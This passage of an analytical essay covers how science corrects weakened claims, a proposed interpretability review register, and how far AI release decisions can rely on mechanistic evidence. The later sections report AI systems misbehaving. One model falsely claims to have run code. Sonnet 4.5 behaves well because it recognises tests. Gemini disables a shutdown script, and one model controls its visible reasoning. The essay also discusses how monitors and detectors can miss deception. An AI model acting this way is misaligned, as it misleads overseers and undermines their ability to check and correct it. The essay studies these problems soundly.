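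| Change of interpretation | The measurements stand, but they mean something else | LeDoux stopped calling the amygdala's threat circuit a fear system |
| Loss of confidence | The authors no longer think their evidence supports the claim, which may still be true | Christopher Chabris doubts his own study of chess masters |
| Retraction | The authors or the journal withdraw the paper because nobody should rely on its results | Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine withdrew a study of hormones and make-up |

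The last two examples come from *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021), which collects psychologists' statements about their own weakened findings. Chabris had reported that chess masters recognise positions faster with the right half of the brain. He now says that he tried several rules for discarding outlying data and kept the one that suited the hypothesis. He adds that the claim may be true, but that his experiment is no reason to believe it. In the other example, a colleague who wanted to use Jones and DeBruine's open data in a workshop told them about a flaw in their statistical model. Once they fixed it, the main effect was no longer significant, and they asked the journal to retract the paper.

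When later work weakens an honest result, the right correction is usually to narrow the claim's scope or reinterpret the result. Cammarata's revision of the superposition evidence, for instance, changes an interpretation. A statement of lost confidence makes sense when the authors know something about their analysis that readers can't see. Retraction would be wrong in most of these cases because it would discard good measurements along with the bad inference.

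### Why authors keep quiet

Rohrer and colleagues started their project after the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the "power pose" effects she had reported. They invited other psychologists to describe findings they had lost confidence in because of their own mistakes. They excluded cases that rested only on other people's failed replications, so the statements are weak evidence of how authors respond to outside criticism. The call attracted about 4,700 page views but only six statements in its first eight months. Seven more arrived after the organisers posted a draft of their paper.

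Many more researchers could have contributed to the project. In an anonymous survey of 316 researchers, 44 per cent had lost confidence in at least one of their findings, and about 12 per cent had a case that met its strict conditions. Only 17 per cent of the reported losses of confidence were public, mostly in later papers, talks or social media posts with no direct link to the original article. The respondents weren't a representative sample, so these figures can't be applied to science as a whole.

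Of those who had kept quiet, 68 per cent did not feel sure enough to say anything, and 46 per cent thought the finding had attracted too little attention to matter. A third worried about hurting their co-authors' feelings, and a quarter knew of no suitable place to publish. A short standard notice would help with the last problem. It would also help those who felt unsure, provided it let them say a claim is in doubt without calling it false.

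### What happens to citations

Publishing a failed replication doesn't reliably reach the people who cite the original. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021), in *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, followed 80 papers that three large projects had tried to replicate. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that succeeded, or about 16 more a year. The gap existed before the replications came out and did not close afterwards. Surprising results may attract more citations and also be more likely to be wrong, so the gap doesn't show that anyone ignored the failed replications. But Serra-Garcia and Gneezy also checked about 2,000 later citations of the failed papers, and only 12 per cent acknowledged the failure.

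Von Hippel (2022), in *Is Psychological Science Self-Correcting?*, compared citations of 98 psychology articles before and after replication attempts appeared in 2015. A failed replication reduced citations by 5 to 9 per cent relative to a successful one, but the effect was not statistically significant. Fewer than 3 per cent of the articles that cited an original study also cited the replication attempt. Schafmeister (2021), in *The Effect of Replications on Citation Patterns*, also found little change, but used replications from the same large project and so does not independently confirm the result.

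Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, found a clearer effect in a larger sample. They compared the citations of 228 papers that had failed to replicate with each paper's own earlier trend. Citations were 20.8 a year rather than the expected 24.1, a 14 per cent shortfall that grew over time. The earlier studies contained far fewer failed replications, so they could easily have missed an effect of this size. Clark and colleagues acknowledge that other criticism of the same findings may have caused some of the decline.

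Combining the estimates gives a rough idea of how many citations continue without a warning. If a paper receives 20.8 citations a year after a failed replication and 12 per cent of them mention the failure, then

20.8 × 0.88 ≈ 18.3

do not. That is 76 per cent of the 24.1 citations it would otherwise have received. Some of these citations will be to a method or a side result that is perfectly sound.

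Hardwicke and colleagues (2021), in *Citation patterns following a strongly contradictory replication result*, found that most articles citing an original study left out the replication that strongly contradicted it. Among those that cited both and still favoured the original, about half explicitly defended it. Defending the original is much better than ignoring the replication, because readers can judge the defence for themselves.

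Retractions have a stronger effect. Clancy's *Does Science Self-Correct?* reports that scientists quickly stop citing retracted work, but that other papers on similar topics also lose citations, even when there is no other reason to suspect them. Retracting a paper because later work had narrowed its conclusion could therefore harm sound research on similar topics. A notice on the paper's own page might be almost as visible as a retraction without implying that the results are worthless, though none of these studies tested such notices.

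### Critics need correcting too

Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson ran three million analyses of resting brains and found a real fault in widely used brain-imaging software. When they published the study in 2016, they also wrote that the results called into question some 40,000 studies, which was an estimate of the entire fMRI literature. Headlines about glitches, bugs and serious flaws followed, as Scientific American's *After Another Statistical Speed Bump* describes.

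Thomas Nichols soon wrote on his research group's blog that 40,000 was the one number he regretted, and tried to work out a better one. According to the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016), about 80 per cent of the papers contained original data. Of those, 59 per cent corrected for multiple tests, and 79 per cent of these used the kind of cluster test that the study had examined:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 ≈ 15,000.

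About 24 per cent of those papers, roughly 3,500, used the lenient thresholds at which the fault was severe. Nichols did not call even these papers wrong, since a strong effect would survive a better test. The calculation also suggested that some 13,000 papers had made no correction for multiple tests at all, a bigger problem that the study had not set out to examine.

The three researchers asked the journal *PNAS* to change two sentences. It refused at first because the request corrected an interpretation, not a fact, but it had agreed by 19 July, within weeks of publication. The corrected paper casts doubt on "a number of fMRI studies" and limits its warning to weakly significant results. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) gives the estimate as at least 10 per cent of 23,000 studies. In response to critics who had called the original test unrealistic, it also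 reports that more realistic task designs did not lower the rate of false positives, so the main finding stood.

This correction was fast, changed the paper itself and left the sound part alone. But the sentence would still be in the paper if *PNAS* had kept to its first decision, and most weakened claims in interpretability raise questions of interpretation too. Critics also make mistakes. Lin and Liu's audit, for example, gives the wrong model for the sparse-feature study and needs its own erratum. Any public list of weakened claims should therefore cover the criticisms as well.

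### What interpretability has now

Much of the field's best-known work is on web pages that the publisher can change. Distill, the online journal that published *Zoom In*, experimented with printing other researchers' comments alongside articles, and Anthropic's interpretability website adopted the practice. Elhage's 2022 paper on superposition includes comments from researchers at DeepMind and at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, who reproduced several of its main experiments. The Redwood researcher added that some results looked quite different with other activation functions. But Elhage and co-authors had invited these comments from people who had already discussed early results with them, so hostile critics had less chance to take part.

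The 2021 paper on transformer circuits includes a correction to its measurements of how strongly attention heads feed into one another. The team's software used a mathematical shortcut that is valid for some properties of a matrix but not for the one they wanted. Chris Olah's note explains the error, shows the old and corrected diagrams, and reports that the heads interact more than the paper had suggested and that two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. A separate note summarises follow-up research to February 2023 and calls the paper's lack of progress on MLPs its biggest weakness.

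Corrections like this are rare on the field's most prominent pages, and this one concerns a programming error, which is easier to admit and describe than a change in what a result means. Preprint servers keep the old version when authors post a new one, but authors don't have to explain prominently what they changed, and people who read the first version may never see the second.

Other evidence appears wherever the person who produced it chose to publish. Nanda's team at DeepMind reported its disappointing results with sparse autoencoders online. *Replication Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, a post on the Alignment Forum, repeated an early test of the method on artificial data and released open code, because the company behind the original had kept its code private. Lan and colleagues describe a comment on a LessWrong post in which the commenter re-tested the indirect-object circuit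 with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces activations wherever the proposed explanation implies that the replacement shouldn't matter. The circuit recovered only fractions of the original logit difference, although the commenter was unsure how to interpret the numbers. Someone who reads only the original circuit paper won't come across this useful evidence.

### A platform for continuous reviewing

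At a computational linguistics conference in July 2026, Lan and colleagues proposed one platform where researchers could post a replication, a failed experiment or a question about a single plot, and others could respond at any time. It would run alongside ordinary peer review. Contributors would build a public record of their reviews, which might help them find jobs.

Users would also develop guidelines for good experiments, debating each one with evidence from the platform. Lan and colleagues give a hypothetical medical example. Researchers claim to have found the parts of a model that detect a possible heart attack, because patching them makes the label "urgent" more probable. The auditors find nothing wrong with the prompts or the code, but when they compare "urgent" with "non urgent", several of the parts have little effect or the opposite effect. This can happen if patching raises the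 probability of both labels. If "urgent" goes from 0.2 to 0.4 and "non urgent" from 0.1 to 0.3, the probability of "urgent" doubles, but it falls from twice that of "non urgent" to about 1.3 times.

The most original part of the proposal is a record of what each claim depends on, down to particular plots and assumptions. If an assumption failed, the software would mark the claims built on it as dubious and alert anyone following them. This would address the main problem with citations, which is that the people who need to know about a correction don't hear about it.

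The difficulty is deciding what "depends on" means. Suppose a claim has two independent arguments behind it, each with a 0.8 probability of being sound. If the claim needs only one, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and losing one argument lowers it to 0.8. If the claim needs both, the probability that both are sound is 0.8² = 0.64, and losing one lowers it to zero. The weighted logical rules that Lan and colleagues suggest could represent both cases, but someone has to choose the right rule for each claim. After the loss of the car circuit, a careless entry could cast doubt on every result from sparse autoencoders, including the human ratings of Bricken's features, which don't depend on that circuit.

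A short list would be manageable to maintain. If two people each spent three hours twice a year on each of 50 claims, they would spend 600 hours a year in total, or between three and four months of full-time work. A platform open to every result and comment would have no such limit on its workload, so Lan and colleagues suggest that AI agents trace the evidence and people check the agents' work.

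Persuading people to take part may be harder than paying for upkeep. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no users yet. The Loss-of-Confidence Project offered contributors a publication and received wide, friendly publicity, but it collected only 13 statements. Public credit for reviewing might attract more people, but only if employers value it.

A small group could also come to control the platform. The platform would verify experts partly by reputation, and the people with the strongest reputation in a method are often those who developed it. Six of the proposal's seven authors list the company Martian as an affiliation. As a safeguard, readers could choose whether to see everyone's contributions or only those of verified experts, and could make their own version of a claim's supporting evidence. These options would protect minority opinions, but a journalist or regulator would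 still have to decide which version to trust.

The proposal also allows numerical scores for how likely a claim is to be valid. Lan and colleagues call these scores suggestions and warn against treating guidelines as a definitive checklist. Readers may still remember only the number, as they could with the 87 per cent score for the indirect-object circuit. A short list of important claims that describes the status of each in words would avoid much of this risk and would not need a large community to start.

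### A status notice for one claim

A notice for the 2022 study of factual recall could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original wording | The study shows "*where* factual associations are stored, but also *how*" |
| Present wording | In GPT and LLaMA models, early and middle MLPs help to recall facts at the last token of the subject. The evidence does not show that one layer stores a given fact. |
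| Kind of change | Change of interpretation, with a narrower scope |
| Reason | Hase and colleagues found that edits work in layers where tracing finds little. Choe and colleagues found a different pattern in Qwen models. Hochman and colleagues found that most facts need several layers. |
| Still sound | The tracing measurements on GPT-2 XL, and ROME's ability to change answers |
| Date | Evidence changed from 2023; notice written December 2026; review due December 2027 |
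| Dependent work: reword | Surveys and papers that cite the study for where facts are stored |
| Dependent work: recheck | Methods that use tracing to choose which layer to edit |
| Dependent work: unaffected | Studies that use ROME only to change a model's answers |

The notice separates dependent work into three groups because work can cite a paper without relying on its weakest claim. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* would need rewording only where it calls the account of factual recall empirically validated. The study of masked diffusion models included its own tracing, so its results would stand. Nobody could keep a complete list of citing papers, but curators could list the surveys, tutorials, software and safety arguments that many others use.

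The date of the next review matters because a notice can go out of date as easily as a paper. If new experiments supported storage in a single layer after all, the curators would revise the wording again and keep the earlier version visible. They would also need a label for claims on which competent researchers still disagree, such as ClinGen's "disputed".

A register would collect these notices, and each original paper would link to its entry. Von Hippel recommends that authors cite replications alongside the original findings, and that search engines and reference databases show replications more prominently. Both would be easier if every important claim had a permanent entry that software could read.

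### Who should issue the notice?

The original authors should have the first chance to draft the notice, because they know details of their work that outsiders would struggle to reconstruct. But a company that sells interpretability tools, or cites its research as evidence that it takes safety seriously, has a reason to delay or soften bad news. It may also gain from a correction. Cammarata's essay, for example, withdrew an old interpretation while promoting a new one that his employer was building on. A register should give the two claims separate entries, so that readers can accept the withdrawal without accepting the replacement.

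Curators with no financial tie to the company that published the claim, or to its direct competitors, should decide the final wording of a correction. A paper's authors could publish a reply beside it, but they shouldn't be able to block it. In such a small field it will be hard to find enough people who understand a method and have no stake in it, so curators should declare their employers and funding on each notice. If a company refused to link its paper to the register of corrections, the entry would still be public, though fewer readers would find it.

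Where possible, authors and critics should write the notice together. Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. Uri Simonsohn re-analysed an expanded version of their data and found that the effect disappeared after adjusting better for how common each name was. According to Rohrer and colleagues, all three then published the new result in a joint commentary. A joint notice would be especially useful for interpretability disputes like the one between Makelov's and Wu's groups, who nearly agreed on the numbers, because both sides could state the result they agree on and how each interprets it.

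Curators can't rerun experiments on closed models such as Claude 3 Sonnet. For claims about these models, the notice should state which results come only from the developer and whether anyone outside the company has been able to check them.

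## How much can a safety decision rest on a mechanistic finding?

AI developers already cite findings about their own closed models when they explain why a model is safe to release, usually in a system card, the document that reports a new model's test results. In Anthropic's recent cards, evidence from inside the model has sometimes changed how the company interpreted a test score, but the latest change in its overall risk rating came from incidents of bad behaviour.

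### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, covers interpretability in a section on whether the rest of the safety assessment is reliable. The team used a natural language autoencoder, which turns the model's activation at one token into a description in words. An investigator based on Claude compared these descriptions with what the model had written. Claude then grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups.

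In one chat, the model could not run code but reported that a game strategy had won "in my runs". The descriptions of its activations at that point included "never actually ran it in the session". In a long conversation about emotional support, the descriptions referred to scoring and reward models, although nobody had mentioned grading. Anthropic did not consider any of the patterns "indicators of significant misalignment concerns".

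Behavioural monitoring had already flagged the transcripts as concerning, so the analysis can reveal kinds of hidden reasoning worth looking for, but not how common they are. All the activations came from an early snapshot of the model, saved before training finished, so the analysis also can't rule out such reasoning in the version that Anthropic released. The false claim about the game is obvious from the transcript, since the model had no tools, and the internal evidence adds only that the model represented the claim as false. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that a tool of this kind can hallucinate the thoughts it is supposed to report. That matters more for the grading example, where the transcript contains little to check the tool's description against.

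Anthropic's wording varies in strength. It wrote that the descriptions "suggested" the model saw the support conversation as a graded exercise, but its caption to the game example says they indicate that the model "is aware" it ran nothing. Anthropic's June 2026 card, *Claude Fable 5*, similarly reports that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware when its reckless actions break the rules.

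The card for Claude Opus 4.6 was more careful to show what its experiment left open. Suppressing the model's internal representations of being tested led to "modest increases in certain forms of misaligned behavior" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude Opus 4.6*). Anthropic offered two explanations. The model might behave worse in real use than in tests, or suspecting a test might be part of how it recognises attempts at misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious in real use.

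Anthropic released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Their card again includes a section on the model's internals. In his review of the card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) called Anthropic's risk judgements "a function of vibes", because the company gathers a lot of data but has no fixed rule for turning it into a decision. He added that most of the decisions were good.

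### Which findings changed a decision?

The clearest case of internal evidence changing a conclusion concerns Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the model's measured rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests and was behaving well to pass them. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8 per cent. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports how this kind of intervention affected different sets of tests. The finding changed what Anthropic could conclude from the score of zero, but Anthropic still released the model.

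Anthropic's 2026 risk rating relied less on internal evidence. In the Fable 5.1 card, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

The rating comes from Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report*. One of the report's main claims is that severe, pervasive and unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. It bases this claim on experience with earlier models, experiments that deliberately train models badly, an analysis of how the company trained the current models, and the alignment assessment, of which interpretability is one part. In an earlier risk report, Anthropic listed "exploratory" interpretability work as one of at least six reasons to think a model could not undermine its own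 assessment. A mistake in the interpretability work would weaken either argument without destroying it.

Probes have a more direct role when they monitor models in use, because a probe's output can affect how a single request is handled. Google DeepMind has deployed probes on Gemini to detect misuse. In *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (2026), Kramár and colleagues reported that existing designs performed poorly when moved from short inputs to long ones, so the team developed new designs. A probe is useful here if it separates harmful requests from harmless ones, even if it doesn't reveal how Gemini plans a cyberattack, and the company can keep measuring how often it fails.

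European law also requires developers to explain their systems, but it does not require a mechanistic account. Annex IV of the EU AI Act lists the technical documentation for high-risk systems, including their general logic, the main design choices and measures that help users interpret the outputs. Legislators agreed in 2026 to postpone the main duties for these systems. Article 86 gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that a credit-scoring system had weighed missed payments heavily, without describing the system's internal mechanisms. If the bank based its explanation on a circuit or a feature and got it wrong, the applicant could receive a false reason and have nothing useful to challenge. Mahale's proposal that companies file a mechanistic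 claim only when most defensible analyses agree would suit explanations of this kind.

### Does the explanation have to be true?

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda's team at DeepMind argues that interpretability researchers should judge their methods by what they achieve. They recommend choosing a goal that matters for safety and then a proxy task, a measurable task on today's models that tracks progress towards that goal. They came to this view through their work on sparse autoencoders. Theyespecially spent much of 2024 reducing the autoencoders' error in reconstructing activations, but could not tell what a smaller error would let anyone do. They learned much more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks.

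They also recommend trying the simplest method first. In one study, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a computer terminal and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and found that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown came first. When they changed the prompt to give shutdown absolute priority, the model always complied, so they did not need to examine its activations. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, drew a similar lesson from Sonnet 4.5, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

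Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy but fail where it matters. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that responds only to explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss a model that deceives people without writing down its intention, so a perfect score wouldn't show that a detector responds to deception itself.

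The two groups agree on more than their titles suggest. Nanda's team warns against optimising too hard for a proxy, recommends testing on different data, and accepts predictions from a proposed explanation as proxy tasks. Joshi and colleagues accept that a method that merely works may be good enough for exploration, and that different uses need different degrees of certainty about the internals. For example, classifying requests only requires a representation that keeps the two classes separable, while editing one piece of knowledge without changing others requires isolating that piece.

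They disagree most about uses where nobody can check the answer, and there Joshi and colleagues have the stronger argument. Google can check its probes by collecting harmful requests, including long ones, and counting how many the probes miss. As long as it keeps checking, it can rely on a probe without knowing exactly why it works. But nobody has a collection of advanced models known to be hiding dangerous goals from their developers. Researchers can train models to have such goals and test a detector on them, but they then need a reason to think that naturally arising goals would look similar inside the network.

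Sonnet 4.5 falls between the two. Subtracting the direction may have revealed how the model behaves when it doesn't detect a test, or it may have disrupted the model's good behaviour in some other way. Comparing the result with the effects of equally large changes in unrelated directions helps distinguish these explanations. To tell them apart, researchers need more evidence than a rise in the misalignment rate, but they don't need a full account of how the model detects tests.

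### Should anyone expect these methods to work?

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, doubt that reverse-engineering will ever be a good basis for safety. They compare large models to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by tracking individual molecules. A model's weights can take up terabytes, while a person can keep only a short explanation in mind, and shortening the explanation means dropping unusual cases, which are often the ones where a model is dangerous. They also cite a 2023 study of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying components behind one task, but the components did worse when the task's format changed slightly.

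Their argument about length applies to a complete explanation of a model. A safety decision may depend on a much narrower question, such as whether the model recognises a test, and a short answer to that could still be useful. Their judgement that returns from the field had been "roughly nonexistent" predates the Sonnet 4.5 audit, but the audit doesn't refute them, because the Sonnet experiment was closer to representation engineering, which they favour, than to a circuit study. Representation engineering studies and changes patterns across many neurons without tracing each component. Hendrycks helped to develop it, so he also has a stake in the comparison.

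In an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for greater investment in interpretability. Hendrycks and Hiscott report that he hoped for an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. Amodei argued that people should be able to examine powerful models for problems such as a tendency to deceive before relying on them, and that interpretability was in a race with the growth of AI capabilities. This is a good reason to fund the research, but not to trust a particular scan today. Hendrycks and Hiscott add that a real MRI scan shows blood flow and broad patterns of activity, not a person's thoughts neuron by neuron.

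### What a clear result is worth

Suppose a developer has an internal test for a dangerous trait, such as a hidden tendency to sabotage safety research. The test detects the trait in 90 per cent of models that have it and wrongly flags 5 per cent of models that don't. Before testing, the developer thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that a new model has the trait. The test finds nothing. The remaining probability is

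P(trait, given a clear result) = (0.02 × 0.10) / (0.02 × 0.10 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0021.

The risk has fallen from 2 per cent to about 0.2 per cent. This is a strong case for release only if the stated error rates apply to this model. They probably came from models that researchers had deliberately trained to have the trait.

Suppose instead that the test has only a 60 per cent chance of being valid, meaning that it responds to the real trait with the stated accuracy. Otherwise it responds to something irrelevant and flags 5 per cent of models whether or not they have the trait. The chance that a model with the trait gets a clear result is then

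0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 0.44,

and the remaining probability is

(0.02 × 0.44) / (0.02 × 0.44 + 0.98 × 0.95) ≈ 0.0094.

The clear result now only halves the risk, to about 0.9 per cent, which is more than four times what would remain if the test were certainly valid.

Making the test more accurate would hardly help. If v is the probability that the test is valid, s is the share of real cases that a valid test detects and f is the share of false alarms, then a clear result multiplies the odds of the trait by

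(1 − v) + v(1 − s)/(1 − f).

The second term can shrink to zero if a valid test never misses, but the first remains. With v at 0.6, no clear result can reduce the odds below 40 per cent of their previous value. Running the same test on a million more prompts doesn't change this limit, because more prompts can't make an irrelevant test relevant. Lowering the limit requires evidence that the test measures the right thing, such as the same answer from a different method or a successful prediction that contradicts those of rival explanations.

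*Making sense of the misalignment risk model* criticises Anthropic's August argument because part of it treats absence of evidence as evidence of absence. A test that finds nothing is evidence that the trait is absent, but that evidence is only as strong as the test's chance of finding the trait if it were present.

### Matching the evidence to the stakes

Whether a remaining risk of 0.9 per cent is acceptable depends on what a mistake would cost and on what else could prevent the harm. Let C be the cost of the harm, m the chance that the other safeguards fail to prevent it, and D the cost of holding the model back. On average, releasing a model that has the trait with probability p costs p × m × C, so release makes sense only if

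p < D / (m × C).

If the harm would be 400 times as bad as holding the model back, and there are no other safeguards, the highest acceptable probability is 1/400, or 0.25 per cent. If other safeguards would prevent the harm four times out of five, this limit rises to 1.25 per cent.

| Harm prevented by other safeguards | Highest acceptable probability | No test (2%) | Clear result, test 60% likely to be valid (0.94%) | Clear result, test certainly valid (0.21%) |
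|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | Hold | Hold | Release |
| 80% | 1.25% | Hold | Release | Release |
| 95% | 5% | Release | Release | Release |

The doubtful test changes the decision only in the middle row. Without other safeguards, the test isn't enough to justify release, and with very strong ones, the developer would release the model even without the test. To justify release, the test would have to be about 98 per cent likely to be valid in the top row and about 42 per cent likely in the middle row.

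So the more harm a mistake could cause, and the less the other safeguards would catch, the more certain developers need to be that a test measures the right thing. In practice:

- An exploratory finding is enough to justify a closer look, because a wasted investigation costs little.
- A tool that helps to filter requests, alongside other protections, needs measured error rates under the conditions where people use it. Nobody has to know the mechanism.
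- A finding that would justify releasing a model the developer would otherwise hold, or removing another safeguard, needs independent replication and tests that rule out rival explanations.

The calculation depends on guesses. If the initial probability of the trait is 10 per cent instead of 2, even a test known to be valid leaves a risk of 1.2 per cent, which is too high for the top row and barely low enough for the middle one. The safeguards must also be able to fail independently of the test. If a developer builds the release test and the monitor from the same examples of bad behaviour, one blind spot could make both fail, so it would be a mistake to count the monitor as extra protection. For irreversible harm, such as a catastrophe, an average loss may be the wrong guide, and a developer should want a wide margin.

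In its August report, Anthropic judged that other measures were only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe caused by unnoticed misalignment throughout a model. By the rule above, the claim that such misalignment is very unlikely needs strong evidence. A study of flagged transcripts from an early snapshot can provide little of that evidence, so most of it has to come from the claim's other supports.

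### Ignoring imperfect evidence

The same test is much more useful when it finds something. Even if it is only 60 per cent likely to be valid, a model with the trait has a 56 per cent chance of being flagged, compared with 5 per cent for a model without it. A flag therefore raises the probability of the trait from 2 per cent to

(0.02 × 0.56) / (0.02 × 0.56 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 0.19.

If we were certain the test was valid, the figure would be 27 per cent. Doubts about validity weaken a worrying result only slightly, but they greatly weaken a reassuring one, because a test that may be measuring the wrong thing can easily miss the trait, while its false-alarm rate stays the same. A developer who dismissed the flag because the science was unsettled would be ignoring a ninefold increase in risk.

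About four in five flags would still be false alarms, so a flag is a reason to pause and investigate, not to abandon the model. Similarly, when a genetic test panel includes a gene with only weak evidence linking it to the disease, a rare variant in that gene shouldn't settle the diagnosis.

Developers may also lose some of the evidence they now use instead of mechanistic findings, such as a model's written reasoning. Reading Gemini's written reasoning was enough to explain its apparent resistance to shutdown. But Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could control the contents of its written reasoning better than nearly all earlier Claude models, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. If written reasoning becomes less informative, an imperfect test of a model's internals may become more useful, but it will be no more likely to be valid.
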